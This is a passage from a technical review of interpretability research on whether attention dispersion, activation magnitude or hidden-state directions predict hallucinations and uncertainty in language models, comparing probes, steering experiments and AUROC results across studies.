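On HaluEval, the score at layer 11 separated hallucinated from accurate answers with an AUROC of 0.77, but Zhang and colleagues do not say in the text which group had the higher scores. Their full detector is a small neural network that takes the average score from every layer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across four datasets and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As with other trained probes, this performance does not show whether higher scores predict hallucinated or accurate answers.

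An ablation on Gemma-2-9B casts doubt on the idea that the score detects a contest between attention and MLPs. Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, so that the score depended only on how evenly the update's projections were spread. The AUROC fell, but not by much:

| Dataset | Projections and attention | Projections only |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.844 | 0.799 |
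| SQuAD | 0.814 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA | 0.841 | 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.772 |

Most of the signal evidently comes from the update itself, not from its disagreement with attention. The signal could partly reflect magnitude, because the softmax produces less even shares for longer updates. Rescaling every update to the same length before the softmax would show how much of the detector's performance depends on magnitude.

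The informative layers also differ from those in ReDeEP. Removing the middle layers did the most damage on three of the four datasets, whereas ReDeEP found the clearest MLP differences in later layers. The two methods measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it less likely that overactive late MLPs explain both.

### Detectors that ignore length or hardly need it

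Two detectors from 2026 don't seem to depend on the length of updates. They allow only partial tests, but if long updates were a strong sign of error, a detector should get worse when it loses access to length.

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measures how much the hidden state turns between layers. The method normalises each layer's state and then computes the cosine distance to the state before it:

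$$\delta^{(\ell)} = 1 - \cos\big(\hat h^{(\ell)},\, \hat h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

This measure is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if the new state is perpendicular to the old one. A trained network combines these shifts with a summary of the hidden states across layers and the change in that summary from one token to the next. Badu does not report whether the shifts are larger for right or wrong answers.

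On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Badu compared the full detector with reduced versions and controls:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.755 |
| Layer-to-layer shifts only | 0.701 |
| No normalisation | 0.689 |
| Best single layer | 0.668 |
| Attention features only | 0.592 |
| Layers in shuffled order | 0.583 |
| Output entropy only | 0.558 |

The shifts predict errors better than attention or output entropy does here. The version without normalisation is the most relevant to magnitude because it gives the network access to the length of the hidden states, but its results are worse. This could be because inputs of very different sizes make training harder, so it does not prove that length is uninformative. Badu also lists growth in the residual stream's norm as a baseline, which would be the most direct comparison, but gives no result for it.

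All these numbers are uncertain. Badu kept 15% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for testing, or about 123. With half the answers wrong, an AUROC of 0.755 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap between the full detector and the version with shifts only is hardly larger than that. Badu also writes that the AUROC drops by less than 3.5 percentage points on other models and datasets, but the paper's table includes a drop of 4.3.

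The second detector, *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026), does include a measure of size. It compresses the hidden states of a whole answer into a fixed grid with twelve channels, such as the average in each quarter of the answer, the final value and the change from start to finish. One channel is the root mean square of each layer's values, which is closely related to the norm. A small transformer uses the grid to estimate whether the answer is correct. Its AUROC averaged 0.825 across three models and four datasets.

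Two steps remove much of the information about the length of the hidden states before the data reaches the classifier. The method first averages blocks of neighbouring coordinates, so values of 5 and −5 in the same block cancel. It then rescales each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one within each answer, so doubling the length of every hidden state in an answer would leave the grid unchanged. The size channel retains only the relative size of the hidden states at different layers, which describes the accumulated state and not the updates.

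Dardini and Calegari then removed the channels one group at a time, using TriviaQA and Qwen3-8B. The AUROC stayed between 0.881 and 0.890, compared with 0.886 for the full grid, so the classifier evidently worked about as well without the size channel. Scrambling the coordinates before averaging lowered the AUROC to 0.713, so the detector depends on which coordinates are active. The other channels still contain some information about relative size, and nobody trained a version on the size channel alone, so the experiment does not show how well size would work by itself.

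The detector's failure on new models also suggests that it did not rely mainly on relative length. When Dardini and Calegari trained it on two of their models and tested it on the third, the AUROC averaged 0.51. A detector that uses coordinates would be expected to fail this test, because coordinates have no shared meaning between models. Length does not depend on how a model arranges its coordinates, so a detector that relied mainly on relative length might have kept some accuracy.

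Other systems leave the choice of features to the classifier. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, feed the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, token by token, into a recurrent network that decides whether to show an answer to customer-support staff. The network reached a precision of 0.95 while showing 70.1% of the answers. It could be using the activations' magnitude, their direction or both, so this result is not evidence that magnitude predicts wrong answers.

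### More features or larger ones?

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, found that disordered input increases a model's internal activity in a different sense. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Each direction $d_i$ has length one and is called a feature, $f_i \ge 0$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

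Suresh and colleagues gave the small language model Pythia 160M text in which they had shuffled single words or longer word sequences. The number of active features rose, most strongly when they shuffled single words. At layer 9, where the effect peaked, text with shuffled single words activated 81 more features on average than normal text. Shuffling patches of pictures also activated more features in an image model, with a peak of 38 extra features. The researchers suggest that the models impose familiar concepts on input that lacks structure.

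This finding is about the number of active features, not the size of their activations. The number can rise while the hidden state gets longer, gets shorter or stays the same length. For example, one feature with an activation of 5 contributes a vector of length 5, and so do 25 perpendicular features with an activation of 1 each. Part of the rise may also come from the autoencoders, which were trained on normal text and may need more features to approximate the unfamiliar hidden states that shuffled text produces.

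A second experiment did use the size of activations. Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 articles, and another model rated each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). Suresh and colleagues recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and used linear regression to predict the rating from these values. At layer 11, the regression explained about 27% of the variation in ratings for new articles, but at layer 18 it did no better than chance.

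Here too, the regression predicts hallucinations from individually weighted features rather than their total size, and each weight can be positive or negative. The measurements come from the article before the model writes anything, so they could reflect the article's subject or style. Some kinds of article may be harder to summarise.

Suresh and colleagues then set the ten most important of the 16,384 features at layer 11 to zero. Among the quarter of summaries with the worst ratings, the average rating improved from 0.91 to 0.72. Some improvement was likely after any change to the model's state, because they had picked these summaries for their extreme ratings. If the rest of the improvement is real, it shows that particular features contribute to hallucination, and measuring a norm would not distinguish those features from harmless ones of the same size.

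### Does a large MLP update mean successful recall?

If MLPs act as memories, a large update could mean that the model has recalled a fact. On that reading, updates should be smaller when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, whereas the magnitude claim predicts that they will be larger.

Sun and colleagues took accurate responses from RAGTruth and asked the model the same questions without the documents. They used GPT-4o to identify the cases where the model still answered correctly, and so must have learned the relevant facts. With the documents supplied, the Knowledge FFNs changed the decoded prediction less in these cases than in hallucinated responses.

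This looks like evidence against the recall reading, but the documents make it hard to interpret. If attention has already copied the right answer from the passage, an MLP that recalls the same answer has little left to change. The earlier example with the year 1932 shows how much this matters:

| What the MLP does | Probability of "1932" before and after | MLP score |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the passage with a wrong year | 90% → 40% | 0.15 |
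| Recalls the same year as the passage | 90% → 99% | 0.02 |
| Recalls the right year with no passage | 50% → 99% | 0.19 |

Successful recall has both the lowest and the highest score in the table. A threshold that catches the harmful override would also flag a model that correctly recalls a fact without a passage. The comparison also mixes knowledge with accuracy, because it compares known, accurate answers with hallucinated ones. A fairer test of recall would compare accurate answers that the model could have given without the document with accurate answers that it couldn't.

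For questions asked without a passage, the evidence suggests that small updates predict wrong answers, though it concerns attention more than MLPs. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked for players' birth years, the vectors that attention carried from the player's name were shorter when the answer was wrong. The players' popularity might explain this, and even if it doesn't, the MLP updates at the name may not have been shorter too.

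Overall, the evidence suggests that large updates can predict either wrong or right answers, depending on the context. A large MLP effect points to a wrong answer when it moves the prediction away from a reliable passage, but it may point to a right one when the model has to answer from memory. Some entropy neurons also write their longest vectors when the text is easy to predict. None of these studies supports a general rule that longer updates mean more uncertainty.

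A direct test would ask a model the same questions with and without a passage. Half the questions would be about facts the model can recall unaided. The test would measure the length of each MLP update and the change in the decoded prediction. Without a passage, the lengths would show whether the recall reading or the magnitude claim is correct. With a passage, the prediction should change a lot only when the model's memory disagrees with the text. The lengths would then show whether MLP updates are larger in those cases or whether an update of ordinary size is enough to change the answer.

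## Is uncertainty carried by the direction of activations rather than their size?

The results on update size may conflict because models represent uncertainty along particular directions of the hidden state, and total length is a poor measure of activation along any one direction. Steering experiments support this explanation. Pushing the hidden state in one direction makes a model refuse questions, while an equally large push in another can make it invent answers. But the amount of activation along a direction is still a magnitude, so magnitude may still signal uncertainty when measured along specific directions.

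### Why length blurs a direction

Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents a property of the text, such as its sentiment, as a direction in the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders, which Suresh and colleagues used on shuffled text, try to find such directions. If $d$ is a direction of length one that represents uncertainty, the hidden state's component along it is $c = h \cdot d$, and

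$$\|h\|^2 = c^2 + \|h_{\text{rest}}\|^2$$

Suppose the rest of the state has length 10. If $c$ rises from 0 to 2, the total length rises from 10 to 10.2. A 2% change in the rest has the same effect, and the topic or the rarity of a word could easily cause one. Calculating the length also squares $c$, which discards its sign, so a $c$ of −2, which might mean that the model is sure, gives 10.2 as well. Liang and colleagues give an example of what a direction can add. A small model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay near an "uncertain direction".

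A tendency for wrong answers to lie further along a direction $d$ is only a correlation. To test whether the direction has a causal role, researchers use steering, in which they replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

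They then used sparse autoencoders to find features active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four types of name, which ruled out features that worked only for films or only for players. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the top unknown-entity feature was active on an invented player, "Wilson Brown", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The top known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men".

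The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has only learned to continue text. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version, whose later training encourages it to decline when it lacks information. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity direction raised the 2B model's refusal rate to almost 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly lowered the refusal rate. In one example, the model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown without steering but invented an answer with it. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

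Both additions were about twice as long as the hidden state, so length can't explain why their effects were opposite. But an addition that long, if perpendicular to the state, turns it by 63 degrees, so the experiment is weak evidence about the small variations that occur naturally. A second intervention avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

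The same directions affect attention. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that models attend more to a name when they answer correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, some of the heads that copy facts from a name to the last position also attended more to known names. Steering a known name's hidden state along the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention, and steering along the known-entity direction increased it. A direction in the residual stream can therefore cause low attention to a name. Whether attention also becomes more dispersed depends on which other tokens receive the lost weight.

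A separate search, which excluded refusals, looked for features more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In an older 2B Gemma chat model, one such feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. This result is a correlation, and the prediction depends on how strongly the feature is active.

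### Refusal by default

Circuit tracing in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in 2025, suggests how a name's familiarity could control refusal. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When a name is familiar to the model, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, so the model can respond.

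When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can't find such a person. If the prompt is plain text with no assistant, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". So the model learned to guess in its original training, and later training added the refusal.

Interventions support most of this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The circuit probably covers only part of the mechanism.

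The circuit may also explain some confident errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct answer ready. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused.

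On this account, missing knowledge strengthens some features and weakens others, so the total length of the activation could rise, fall or stay the same. For example, a familiar name might have an activation of 3 along the known-entity direction and 0 along the unknown-entity direction, and an unfamiliar name the reverse. If the two directions are perpendicular and the rest of the state has length 4, the total length is 5 in both cases.

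Reading the directions instead of the length would still miss some errors. In the Karpathy case, the misfire left the features that should have signalled missing knowledge too weak. With a learned falsehood such as "Sydney", the circuit could produce the error without any misfire.

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

A model can also rate its own confidence when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model computes this rating only on request or has already evaluated its answer before the request. Their main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a newline and instructions to choose one of ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the hidden state at the newline contains no information about the request that follows.

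Kumaran and colleagues found that steering at the newline changed the model's confidence rating. Vectors for high confidence raised it and vectors for low confidence lowered it, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, where the model produces the rating, but only in later layers. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect. The model seems to evaluate the answer at the newline and retrieve the result later.

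The newline's hidden state might contain the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. To check this, they replaced the newline state in one question with the state from another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping states between questions with similar ratings.

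Blocking attention showed the same route through the newline. With a shorter prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking its attention to the neighbouring token, as a control, changed about 10%. Blocking its attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

The rating also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and a probe on the newline state explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the rating predicted correctness less well than the answer's average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

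These probe results are correlations. In the same study, probes could also decode confidence from tokens where steering had no effect, so a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use there.

### The same layers for answers and uncertainty

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, 2025) asked whether a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network as its answers. They first sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. It is a logistic regression, so its output depends on a single direction in that hidden state.

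For causal tracing, they replaced the starting vectors of the question's subject with zeros, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored one hidden state at a time and recorded the probability $m$ of the correct first token and the probe's output $p$. If answers and uncertainty depend on the same places, both should recover by the same proportion when a state $s$ is restored:

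$$\frac{m_s - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_s - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if restoring a state brings $m$ halfway back from 0.2 to 0.8, then $p$ should also return halfway. In most of the eight models, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. It explained less when whole attention or MLP layers were removed, with a median of 33% across 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it did better than chance in 36 of them.

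Teplica and colleagues conclude that on factual questions, uncertainty and accuracy depend on largely the same parts of the model. That seems reasonable at the level of whole layers, but a layer could still contain separate circuits for the two. The team intervened on the model but measured uncertainty only through a probe trained to predict accuracy, so some overlap is expected. The results show what the probe's output depends on, but the model itself may never use the direction the probe reads.

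The causal tracing also left out questions where the correct token had a probability of 5% or less, because accuracy can't fall much further there. This excluded confident errors such as "Sydney", where it would be most useful to know whether uncertainty and accuracy diverge.

This finding does not necessarily conflict with the separate evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues describe. They found that steering at the last token before the answer did not affect the later rating. The probe estimates whether the model can answer a question, while the rating concerns an answer it has already given. The probe's estimate could therefore reflect the model's recall of the fact, and the rating could come from evaluating the finished answer.

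### Directions built from words for doubt

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty directions without correctness labels. It starts with lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, it estimates which direction in a middle-to-late layer makes the model more likely to produce that word. The estimate is based on how small changes in that layer affect the final hidden state, averaged over many texts.

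In each category, they averaged the directions for doubt, averaged those for certainty and subtracted the second from the first. They then adjusted the four results to make them perpendicular. If the columns of $U$ are the four directions, the method reads a hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$\alpha = U^\top \frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad A = \left\|\,\text{softplus}\!\left(2\,\frac{\alpha}{\|\alpha\|}\right)\right\|$$

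Softplus is the function $\log(1+e^z)$, which turns negative inputs into small positive numbers. The first division removes the length of the hidden state, and the second removes the overall strength of its alignment with the four directions, so the score depends only on orientation. For example, coordinates of 0.1 in every direction give a score of 2.63, and so do coordinates of 0.01, while coordinates of −0.1 or −0.01 give 0.63.

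Braun and colleagues computed an orientation measure that ignores vector length at the marker where a model stops reasoning and begins its answer. They compared only responses of similar length. Across three reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion parameters and four benchmarks, the AUROC for predicting errors was 0.66 to 0.68 for orientation alone and 0.68 to 0.71 for orientation multiplied by average output entropy. Orientation can therefore predict errors without information about vector length, but only moderately well.

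This is again a correlation, and the score may be detecting doubt the model has already written down. If the reasoning includes "I'm not sure" several times, the final hidden state could well lie closer to words for doubt. Testing the score on reasoning with no such phrases would show how much it adds beyond what the text already states.

They also steered the models by adding the directions to the hidden state, scaled in proportion to its length. The models then hesitated even on simple questions, and one lost confidence in the passage of its reasoning where they added the ambiguity direction. Adding the directions can therefore influence what a model writes, but this doesn't establish that the model normally uses them to represent uncertainty.

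The four categories also suggest that different causes of uncertainty have different directions. In a preliminary test, Braun and colleagues compared prompts that created each kind of uncertainty without naming it. The activation difference for ambiguity decoded to words such as "ambiguous", and the one for incompleteness to "cannot" and "unable". A norm would combine these into one number. However, incompleteness covers both missing context and missing knowledge, so this method doesn't separate those two either.

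### Size along a direction is still a size

The experiments differ in how well they separate direction from size:

| Result | Kind of evidence | Does it separate direction from size? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity directions change refusals (Ferrando and colleagues) | Intervention | Yes, similar sizes have opposite effects |
| A feature predicts wrong answers (Ferrando and colleagues) | Correlation | No, it uses the size along one direction |
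| Known-answer features prevent refusal in Claude | Intervention | No, the strength of the features also changes |
| Steering changes stated confidence (Kumaran and colleagues) | Intervention | Yes, the same scale has opposite effects |
| Swapped states change stated confidence (Kumaran and colleagues) | Intervention | No, length and direction change together |
| Accuracy and probe output change together (Teplica and colleagues) | Intervention, read through a probe | No, removing an update changes both |
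| Orientation predicts errors (Braun and colleagues) | Correlation | Yes, the score discards length |

One could defend the magnitude claim by arguing that the activation of an uncertainty feature is itself a magnitude. The hidden state's component along a direction is $c = \|h\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the hidden state $h$ and the direction, so the length of $h$ does affect it. Some evidence from Claude fits this argument, since activating the known-answer features more strongly made the model more likely to invent a paper. The size of the component can therefore matter, as well as the direction.

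But this claim is much weaker than the original. The researcher has to find the right direction first, and whether activation along it should rise or fall with uncertainty depends on the direction chosen. Activation along the known-entity direction, for example, should fall when knowledge is missing. Total length could replace this measurement only if the chosen direction accounted for most of the difference in length between prompts, and none of these studies shows that it does.

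Extra length in other directions can weaken the uncertainty signal, because normalisation scales the whole hidden state by one factor before later layers receive it. Entropy neurons are an exception to the view that direction rather than size carries uncertainty, because they lower confidence by changing the hidden state's total length.

The original claim also concerns the updates that attention blocks and MLPs write, while most of these experiments measure or change the accumulated hidden state. Whichever component writes the unknown-entity direction might write a longer vector for unfamiliar names, or one of the same length that points in a different direction. These studies don't compare update lengths for known and unknown names, so the original claim could still be true, but it isn't needed to explain their results.

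A direct comparison would use known and unknown names of similar frequency and split each update into its component along the unknown-entity direction and the remainder. If the update's total length still helped predict errors after controlling for that component, length would contain additional information. Otherwise, the useful part of the magnitude claim would be that updates are larger along certain directions when models lack knowledge.

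## Do these signals add anything to the model's output probabilities?

Attention entropy and update length are worth computing only if they help detect errors that the output probabilities don't. In the most direct test so far, they added almost nothing to a probe that already used the output probabilities and a hidden state. The hidden state helped, but by a useful amount in only one of three models.

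### Probes with more and more information

Liang and colleagues trained four probes to predict whether an answer was wrong. Each probe received everything the previous one had, plus one more kind of observation:

| Probe | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Meanings | Eight numbers that describe how 20 sampled answers and the main answer group by meaning, including semantic entropy |
| Token probabilities | Ten numbers from the output distribution, such as average entropy and the answer's average log-probability |
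| Hidden state | The state of the last answer token at layer 17, compressed to 128 numbers (512 for Llama) |
| Component updates | Attention entropy, lookback ratios and the length of each layer's update, compressed to 128 numbers (256 for Llama) |

The table gives each probe's AUROC, and the last row includes both attention dispersion and activation magnitude. The test used 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (facts about named entities) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). It covered the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

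| Dataset | Model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen chat | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama chat | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA | Qwen chat | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
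| PopQA | Llama chat | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU | Qwen chat | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama chat | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

On average, token probabilities add 0.007, the hidden state 0.009 and component updates 0.002. Most of the hidden state's gain comes from the Qwen chat model, where it adds 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. But the Llama chat model was also instruction-tuned, and its gains are only 0.005 and 0.008.

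Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Even if all 3,000 questions had been in the test set and half the answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.91 would have a standard error of about 0.006. Comparing probes on the same questions cancels part of this error, but a gain of 0.001 or 0.002 could still easily be due to chance.

On PopQA, the AUROC for the Qwen chat model falls from 0.965 to 0.960 when the probe also gets the component updates. Extra inputs could not make an ideal probe worse, because it could ignore them, but a real probe has to learn what to ignore from a limited set of examples, and more inputs give it more chances to fit accidental patterns. The drop therefore doesn't mean that component updates contain less information than the hidden state.

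Liang and colleagues chose the layer and the amount of compression that gave the last probe its best validation result, which if anything favours the component updates. But they pooled the attention measurements, which discards differences between heads. Earlier studies found much of the signal in those differences, so the figures are a lower bound on what component updates could add.

The experiment adds attention entropy and update length to the probe after the hidden state, so it doesn't measure what these two signals would add to output probabilities alone. For the Qwen chat model on TriviaQA, the hidden state and component updates together add 0.026, and the two signals would probably add less by themselves. The baseline already includes information from 20 extra sampled answers, so the gain might be larger for someone who can't sample them.

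### Confident errors

Output probabilities are least helpful when the model is confident and wrong. To examine this case, Liang and colleagues progressively removed the least confident answers and tested the probes on the rest. They measured AUPRC, the average share of flagged answers that are wrong as the probe flags more answers. For a probe that flags answers at random, AUPRC equals the overall share of wrong answers.

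All four probes got worse as confidence rose, but on TriviaQA and PopQA the hidden state's advantage over the output probabilities grew. This makes sense because when every remaining answer has a probability above 95%, the probabilities hardly differ, while the hidden states still can. On MMLU, no probe was consistently better than the others. The results are less certain at the highest confidence levels, where fewer than 50 wrong answers remained.

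One possible explanation is that the hidden state contains information in directions that have little direct effect on the logits, which are the directions entropy neurons write to. Liang and colleagues separated these weak directions from the rest. In the Qwen models, they make up about 4% of the dimensions but 22% of the hidden state's squared length, compared with 4% of the squared length in Llama. A probe on the weak part alone predicted correctness well, but adding the weak part to a probe on the strong part made almost no difference.

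The hidden state's advantage must therefore come mostly from directions that the unembedding uses. Part of this advantage may exist only because the baseline reduces the output distribution to ten numbers, which describe how spread out it is but not which tokens are likely. A hidden state can reveal the subject of an answer, and models make more errors on some subjects than on others. A probe given the full list of token probabilities would be a stronger baseline and might narrow the gap.

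### Available and usable information

Liang and colleagues also argue from the structure of the transformer that inner observations contain all the information in outer ones. Adding up the component updates gives the hidden state, the unembedding turns the final hidden state into token probabilities, and grouping possible answers by meaning gives a distribution over meanings. Each step can lose information but cannot create any. For example, updates of 3 and −1 have the same sum as updates of 1 and 1, so the original pair can't be recovered from the sum.

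Output probabilities are enough to predict a target, such as whether an answer is correct, if the target depends only on information that those probabilities keep from the hidden states. But if a right answer and a wrong one both have a probability of 95%, no score based only on that probability can tell them apart, though one that uses the hidden states might.

This argument applies to the complete set of updates. Attention entropy and update length also come from the innermost level, but they only summarise the updates, so the argument doesn't necessarily extend to them. For example, updates of (3, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (2, 0), while updates of (−3, 0) and (1, 0) add up to (−2, 0). The lengths are 3 and 1 in both cases, although the sums point in opposite directions and could lead to opposite predictions. Similarly, a head has zero attention entropy whether it puts all its weight on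 the right date or on a wrong one. Either measure could therefore contain less information about an error than the output probabilities do.

Even complete information may be hard to use. With fixed weights, the prompt determines every hidden state, so it contains at least as much information as the hidden states. Yet a logistic regression on the words of a trivia question would poorly predict whether the model can answer it. The model's layers make some of this information easier for a probe to extract. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish the information an observation contains from the information a particular kind of estimator can use.

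No established score outperformed the probe at the same level. Semantic entropy came close to its probe, while a simplified RAUQ, which used one attention head per layer, trailed its probe by the most. The probes were trained on labelled answers, so some of the gap comes from training rather than the choice of observation.

### Larger gains over a weaker baseline

Hidden states helped more in an earlier experiment. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier on token probabilities and entropies and another that also received hidden states. The table compares both classifiers' AUROCs with that of the best single score that needs no training. The last column gives the AUROC of the classifier with hidden states when it was trained on the other dataset.

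| Test data | Model | Best single score | Trained on output | + hidden states | Trained on other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma 7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.861 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| CoQA | Gemma 7B | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| CoQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.764 |
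| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.725 |

Hidden states add between 0.013 and 0.140 here. This baseline, unlike Liang and colleagues', includes no information from sampled answers, so hidden states have more room to improve on it. The table also shows why a trained detector should be compared with a trained baseline. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the full classifier beats the best single score by 0.124, but 0.038 of that gain comes from training on the output features alone.

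Another result makes it doubtful that the classifier measures the model's own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2's answers through Gemma and trained a classifier on Gemma's hidden states. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.925, higher than the 0.897 from Llama 2's own hidden states. Gemma's hidden states cannot contain Llama 2's uncertainty, but they may differ between right and wrong answers because Gemma learned the relevant facts in training. A classifier trained on a model's own hidden states could likewise detect whether the finished answer matches facts the model has learned.

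### Moving a detector to new data or a new model

The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit remains when the dataset changes. TriviaQA tests recall, while CoQA asks about a supplied passage. AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.044 with the change. On Gemma and Llama 3, this left the classifier within about 0.01 of the best untrained score. The classifier kept a large advantage only on Llama 2. The comparison slightly favors the untrained scores, because Liu and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results.

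The classifier's performance dropped less when the subject changed than when the task changed. Liu and colleagues divided MMLU's subjects into two groups, trained the classifier on one and tested it on the other, and AUROC fell by at most 0.025. Both groups were multiple choice, so the classifier may have learned something about how the model represents its choice of letter, whatever the subject.

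Attention-based probes also lose accuracy on new data, as Head Entropy and Lookback Lens did. RAUQ's heads, which are not chosen for predicting errors, transferred between tasks better than van Dijk's. Transferring to a new model is harder still, and Dardini and Calegari's detector dropped to chance when tested on one.

Untrained scores avoid some of these problems, but their quality varies from task to task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four tasks: answers based on supplied documents (RAGTruth), short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist. The paper ranked the estimators on each task and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

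When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average $\tau$ was only 0.09 to 0.13. If there are no ties, about 55% of pairs of estimators kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, $\tau$ was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 for nonexistent things. A method's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will be the best choice for another task.

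### Answer length as a competitor

On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, the best predictor of hallucination was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. The LLM-Check attention score came second with 0.69. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Longer answers contain more claims, and one unsupported claim is enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated.

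The attention score also depends on length. Its correlation with token count was 0.61, and Agnimo and colleagues think this may be because the score sums contributions from all the tokens. They therefore also tested it within each fifth of the answers, grouped by length. Within these groups, token count was only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. For Llama-2-13B, the attention score was no better than chance on the shortest answers but reached an AUROC of 0.77 on longer ones.

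This is one of the better signs that attention can add to output probabilities. Within the same fifths, the answer's probability predicted errors at near or below chance for both Llama models, so the attention score detected errors that the probability did not. For Mistral-7B, the probability did predict errors, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75. Agnimo and colleagues did not test whether combining the two scores improves detection. The attention score measures how much tokens attend to themselves, not how widely attention spreads, so its success doesn't directly support the dispersion claim.

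### Labels, baselines and test sets

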